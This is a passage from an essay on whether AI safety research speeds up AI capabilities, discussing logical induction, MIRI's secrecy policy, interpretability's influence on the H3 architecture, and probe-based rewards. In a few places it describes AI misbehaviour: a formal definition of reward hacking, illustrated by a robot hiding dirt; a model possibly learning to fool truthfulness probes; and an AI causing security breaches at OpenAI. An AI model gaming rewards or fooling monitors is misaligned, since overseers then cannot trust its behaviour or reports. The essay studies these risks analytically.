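where N is the model's size, D is the amount of training text, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a computing budget between size and text in the best way, the size term is about 0.82 times the text term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the text term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the error. The developer could then use 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less text. That is tiny compared with 500,000, so reaching human efficiency would take a different way of learning.

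Companies may not need models that learn as efficiently as humans to make progress. As the essay points out, they train a model once and then use it in billions of conversations, so even very wasteful training can pay for itself. This weakens the second part of the original claim where data is plentiful or companies can buy it.

The essay says that even millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended tasks, although a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours. If a safety researcher found a way for a household robot to learn from very few attempts, the discovery would prevent some accidents and also ease the data shortage that holds back the rest of the robot industry.

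## Whether safety research far from machine learning avoids the problem

Agent foundations, formal proofs, AI policy and security seem to avoid the problem. Researchers who never train a model don't need human labels, practice runs or pretraining text, so they have no reason to look for better sample efficiency, and they don't fix simple behaviours either. A law that makes companies report accidents, or security that prevents model theft, doesn't give developers a new way to train models.

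Policy and security work can still speed up AI by making it more profitable. An official safety certificate would help the household robot's manufacturer sell it, just as a repair would. Better security could make a company more willing to fund an expensive model, because rivals would be less likely to steal it. But neither would contribute an idea about how to build AI. Agent foundations is a harder case because it studies how an intelligent system should reason, and somebody might use that research to build one.

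### Prices for unproved claims

Logical induction is a well-known result in agent foundations. Scott Garrabrant, Andrew Critch and three colleagues published it in 2016 through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Critch later argued that safety advances almost always shorten AI timelines.

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but real reasoners don't. A mathematician can understand every word of a conjecture without knowing whether it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to know what probabilities a reasoner should give to such claims before anyone has proved or disproved them.

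They imagined a market in which each claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the claim is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. If the reasoner prices both a claim and its negation at 60 cents, a trader can sell it one share of each for $1.20 and later pay out exactly $1, for a certain profit of 20 cents.

Traders can also profit from patterns. Suppose the reasoner charges 20 cents a share for each of 1,000 claims, each stating that a different, very distant digit of π is a 7. Nobody has time to calculate the digits, but about a tenth of the claims will turn out to be true. A trader who sells the reasoner one share of each claim collects $200 and pays out about $100. To stop losing money, the reasoner has to move its prices towards 10 cents.

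A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can calculate reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that any such reasoner learns patterns like the one in the digits, often long before it could calculate the answers. Its probabilities also become consistent in the long run, so if one claim implies another, the second ends up at least as likely as the first.

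They also gave an algorithm that meets the condition. In outline, it does the following each day:

1. It takes a few more strategies from a list of all possible trading strategies and gives each a limited budget.
2. It works out what trades they would make, in total, at any given set of prices.
3. It searches for prices at which those trades would earn almost nothing, whichever claims turn out to be true.

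MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2016), calls the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)". A developer who ran it would gain very little, because the list of strategies never ends and the guarantees concern what happens eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. A language model, by contrast, can make a rough guess about an unproved claim in seconds.

The ideas behind logical induction might be more useful than the algorithm itself. An AI that proves theorems has to decide which conjectures deserve hours of computing, and good probabilities for unproved claims would help it choose. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI for years and helped develop logical induction, concedes in a footnote to *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2016) that a formal understanding of this kind of uncertainty might improve capabilities as well as alignment. But two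 years after logical induction was published, MIRI wrote that machine-learning researchers weren't using it and that it had never been meant for them.

### Why MIRI kept its research private

MIRI's *2018 update* (November 2018) announced that the organisation would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. It chose this policy partly because a successful theory of alignment might also help people build more capable AI.

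MIRI used two comparisons to explain the uncertainty. One was interval arithmetic, in which a computer gives the square root of 2 as a pair of bounds, such as 1.414 and 1.415, instead of a single rounded number. The bounds show how large the error could be, but calculating them doesn't make programs faster. If alignment theory turned out like this, MIRI would want to spread it as widely as possible.

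The other comparison was to probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning. Nobody can sort cat pictures with probability theory alone, and an engineer can build a program that sorts them without thinking much about the theory. If alignment theory similarly led to advances in AI capabilities, publishing it might do harm. MIRI thought it very hard to tell the two cases apart beforehand, since an idea's consequences might take five or ten years to appear. It treated many of its ideas as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless".

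A MIRI board member recalled that the institute had anxiously checked that logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it, although the work involved no practical engineering.

MIRI also had reasons for the policy that were unrelated to danger. Its researchers reported that they thought more freely in private, where they didn't first have to consider how an idea might be misused. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and seemed to help few people. MIRI also acknowledged that some of its fears might look "paranoid or silly" on reflection. So the policy shows that MIRI took seriously the possibility that its work could speed up AI, but not that it thought this was likely.

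Much of the private work was also closer to building AI than logical induction was. Researchers wrote software and looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of gradual adjustment used to train neural networks. They wanted something as widely applicable and much easier to align, but didn't aim to beat existing methods on speed. Success would have produced a new way of building AI, so there was more reason to keep this work secret than there was for logical induction.

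MIRI expected the policy's drawbacks to be less outside criticism, fewer collaborations, and more difficulty recruiting researchers and persuading donors. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the experiment, at least as a way to learn what such secrecy leads to.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Because the research failed, outsiders can't tell whether its success would have helped capabilities researchers. Over the next two years, MIRI searched for more promising plans and supported its older research on a smaller scale.

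### The worst case for theory

Companies have little reason to pay for theoretical safety work. A theorem about agents may apply to almost any AI system, so a company that funded it couldn't keep the benefits from its competitors. But a company that stops its own chatbot from making racist remarks gets most of the benefit itself, and would probably do the work without outside help. This makes theory attractive to people who want to do work that wouldn't otherwise get done.

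But it also means that theory could do more harm. If an applied safety project accidentally improves capabilities, a company would probably have found the same improvement soon afterwards, whereas an improvement from a theoretical project might otherwise have taken years to find.

In the worst case, a theory provides the missing step that makes systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) reliable enough to sell, but isn't good enough to make AGI safe. Companies then reach AGI sooner, with more money and unjustified confidence. This scenario requires the same conditions as the one about early repairs, such as failures that come abruptly, and it also requires the theory to apply to real systems at the right moment.

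A theoretical project could speed up AI about as much on average as an applied one, even if it will almost certainly have no effect. The following figures are invented. An applied project with a 50% chance of producing a useful training method a month early has an expected speed-up of about 15 days. A theoretical project with a 1% chance of bringing AGI forward by five years has an expected speed-up of about 18 days. Even if 100 independent projects each carried that 1% risk, there would be a 37% chance that none of them sped up AI. A long record of harmless theory papers would therefore be weak evidence that the next one is harmless.

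The lack of commercial interest also raises the possible benefit of this research. If strong AI can't be made safe without a theory of agency, companies may not develop that theory in time, and altruistic researchers will have to. Someone who accepts the worst-case argument could reasonably do the research and be careful about publishing it, which is roughly what MIRI tried.

MIRI also thought the danger was smaller if AGI was close. If existing methods are about to produce AGI, a new theory has little time to influence capabilities research. But AI systems that can do research might turn a theorem into a working program much faster than people would, so the usual delay between theory and application may not last.

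### Theory that helps with aiming

Defenders of theory reply that knowledge can be very useful for safety and much less useful for capabilities. Soares compares alignment with aiming a rocket at the Moon. Engineers who had never heard of calculus might get a rocket into space after years of trial and error, but they wouldn't know how to steer it to a landing. A theorist might begin with a simpler problem, such as how fast to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round Earth with no air. Close to the ground, the answer is

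v = √(gR)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and R is the Earth's radius, about 6.37 million metres. This gives about 7.9 kilometres per second. Anyone planning an orbit needs to know this, but it is no help in designing an engine.

MIRI draws a similar lesson from evolution, which produced human intelligence without any theory of intelligence. If developers can also reach AGI by trial and error, theory might add little to their progress but still be needed to control the result.

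The comparison doesn't separate the two completely, because rocket engineers also use calculus. Infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI highlighted in 2020, shows how agent foundations could also improve capabilities. It is a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis the reasoner can consider may be wrong. A household robot is always in that position, since no model of a home is complete. A practical version might stop the robot from acting on false certainty, but it might also let the robot work in more kinds of homes.

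Negative results separate safety from capability more clearly. A 2022 paper gives a mathematical definition of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what people wanted. It calls a stand-in reward hackable if some change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward, which measures what people want. If designers want a clean home but reward the household robot for a lack of visible dirt, that reward is hackable because the robot can raise it while leaving the home dirtier, by sweeping dirt under the rug instead of removing it. The paper proves that if a system may behave in any way, including choosing at random, a stand-in reward is hackable unless it ranks all behaviours as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every behaviour.

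The manufacturer could use this proof as a reason to limit what the robot can do and to avoid relying on a stand-in reward alone, though it couldn't use the proof to build a better robot.

### Whether irrelevant research is any use

Research that has no bearing on real systems is unlikely either to speed up AI or to make it safer. Outside experts raised a version of this problem when they reviewed some of MIRI's papers for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One paper was about how a program could trust proofs about programs like itself, including its own updated versions. In comments that MIRI reproduced in its response, a reviewer pointed out that the paper was motivated by self-updating programs but didn't work through a concrete example of one.

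A theory can improve safety only if somebody eventually applies it, and the work that makes it applicable may also make it useful for other purposes. The dilemma is weaker for policy and security, which can reduce danger without changing how a model works. It is also weaker for results such as the one on reward hacking, which mainly help people avoid a mistake.

Researchers can also partly avoid the problem through the order in which they work. A reply to Richard Ngo's proposal for classifying research suggests that anyone assembling a dangerous machine should, if possible, add the parts that make it dangerous last. Researchers could likewise begin with the parts of a theory of agents that nobody can yet use to build an agent. The reply adds that there may no longer be time for this, and that theories of alignment might need to be applicable quite soon.

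### How much safety work relies on capable models

The 2026 analysis that used a language model to score safety research also compared different kinds of work. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed written instructions to score papers and blog posts from 1 to 4, based on how much the main result depended on frontier models, the most capable models at the time of the research. It scored 477 of the 521 papers and posts and set aside the other 44 for lack of evidence.

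| Score | What the main result required | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No experiments on AI models | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Better models strengthened the result but were not essential | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | Frontier models | 13 | 2.7% |

The two lowest groups contain 64.4% of the contributions. All 43 scored papers on theory and agent foundations fell into these groups, with an average score of 1.10, so about nine in ten of them needed no model. Tests and benchmarks relied much more on capable models, and 62.5% of them scored 3. Frequently cited contributions tended to score higher, with a median of 3 compared with 2 for all contributions.

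The scores are approximate. The analyst labelled ten contributions by hand, and the model gave the same score to only five. For the other five, one gave a 2 and the other a 3. When the analyst deliberately slanted the instructions first one way and then the other, the share of a sample of 100 in the two lowest groups ranged from 53% to 65%. The result for theory is probably more reliable than the overall percentage, since few theory papers were near the boundary between 2 and 3.

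The scores measure only how much safety research draws on AI progress, not how much it contributes to that progress. A proof that scores 1 could inspire the training method used in the 2030s, while a paper that scores 4 because it tests the newest model for deception might be of no use for building a stronger one. To measure the contribution, somebody would have to find advances in capability that drew on a safety result and estimate how much later they would have come without it. Contributions from 2019 to 2025 may also be too recent for this, if theory takes a decade to be applied.

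A low score does not guarantee that safety research avoids making AI more capable. Of the 104 interpretability contributions, 86.5% scored 1 or 2, but interpretability work has already influenced the design of language models.

### From induction heads to a new architecture

Interpretability researchers study trained models, usually to understand them rather than improve them. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a mechanism called an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it then will follow it again. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Okafor", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt.

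Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer, which is the standard design for language models. A transformer uses attention, which compares every word or piece of a word with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, so doubling the length little more than doubles the work. But they had been worse at language than transformers, and Fu and colleagues wanted to find out why.

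They tested small models on two artificial tasks. In associative recall, a model reads a sequence such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to answer 2, because 2 followed the earlier "a". In the induction head task, it has to recall what came after a special marker. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
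| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 (new state space model) | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs couldn't reliably remember what followed a particular item or compare items far apart. They built a new layer, H3, to do both. In the example, it could work like this:

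1. A short-term memory holds the previous item. When 2 arrives just after "a", a multiplication lets the 2 through.
2. A long-term memory stores the 2 while the rest of the sequence goes by.
3. When "a" appears again, another multiplication releases the 2 as the answer.

The improvement carried over to ordinary text, where H3 closed most of the gap between older state space models and a transformer. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower is better. Among models with about 125 million parameters, the two older state space designs scored 24.9 and 24.0, H3 scored 21.0 and the transformer scored 20.6.

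A version of H3 with two attention layers did better than the transformer, scoring 19.6. But one of the older designs scored 19.8 when Fu and colleagues gave it two attention layers, so H3's own design contributed little to the improvement over the transformer. They also took the associative recall task from earlier research. Interpretability mainly gave them a reason to believe that success on these small tasks would matter for real language.

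A forum post, *Interpretability externalities case study*, presents H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It adds that a later design, Hyena, built on H3 and also drew on the work on induction heads. One commenter replied that people had credited interpretability with advances before, but that none had contributed to the best models or kept its advantage as models grew. The commenter warned against taking much comfort from this, because so few advances of any kind last that each failure is little evidence, and one lasting success could have a very large effect.

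The tasks themselves have lasted. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) still uses associative recall to test new state space models.

Another commenter thought interpretability was harmful overall because capabilities researchers, who are more numerous and have an easier problem than alignment researchers, would exploit most new insights first. They recommended studying models' values specifically, instead of how models work in general. Someone replied that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may make little difference, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be extremely valuable. They added that broader research is more likely to help with problems nobody has thought of yet.

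### Interpretability as a training tool

By 2026, researchers were also using interpretability to train models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes early successes in using a model's attention patterns to decide which parts of its reasoning to reward or which attempts to explore. This is capabilities research, because its aim is better reasoning. Systematically turning such findings into better training methods remains a challenge, according to the survey.

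*Features as Rewards*, by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, has a clearer safety purpose, which is to make a model invent fewer facts. Goodfire's researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model, to estimate whether a claim was likely to be true. They then used these estimates as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to Goodfire, the model invented fewer facts and got no worse at other things.

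The probes replace an outside judge that would be too expensive to use on every claim, which is the kind of saving that critics expect from safety research. Goodfire's researchers could also keep using the probes after training to improve results by using more computing time on each answer. Another company might try the same approach on other qualities that a model represents internally but that are expensive to judge from outside.

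It is unclear how much the approach will achieve. Goodfire's *Intentional design* presents it as a way to guide what models learn, including their values. But a model might learn to fool the probes instead of becoming more truthful. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, two of Goodfire's leaders agreed that the company's techniques were immature and probably shouldn't yet be used on frontier models.

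Designing a model from the start to be understandable usually makes it less capable, so this part of the field still has an alignment tax. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, reports that such models typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks.

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much to worry. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists reducing the downside risks of the research as an unsolved problem. Another of its questions is how interpretability could help draw out a model's hidden abilities, which would make safety tests more thorough but could also improve products. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sort the risks into false confidence, tools that fail in use, exploitation by attackers and neglect of other safety work. Faster progress in capabilities isn't one of their categories.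 They advise care in publishing details that would help attackers but reject restrictions on the research itself, because openness lets others check results and find failures.

The largest companies have meanwhile moved interpretability closer to their everyday work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving specific problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on catching bad behaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning, finding its causes, and predicting how training will affect alignment.

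Demand for interpretability research comes partly from safety failures. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Sam Altman spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. This shows that OpenAI considers interpretability valuable, but not that interpretability has made its models more capable. Still, a team that can trace a bad behaviour to its cause in training could use the same skill to find out why a model fails at programming. Interpretability seemed harmless because it was far from model development, but it moves closer as it becomes more useful for safety.
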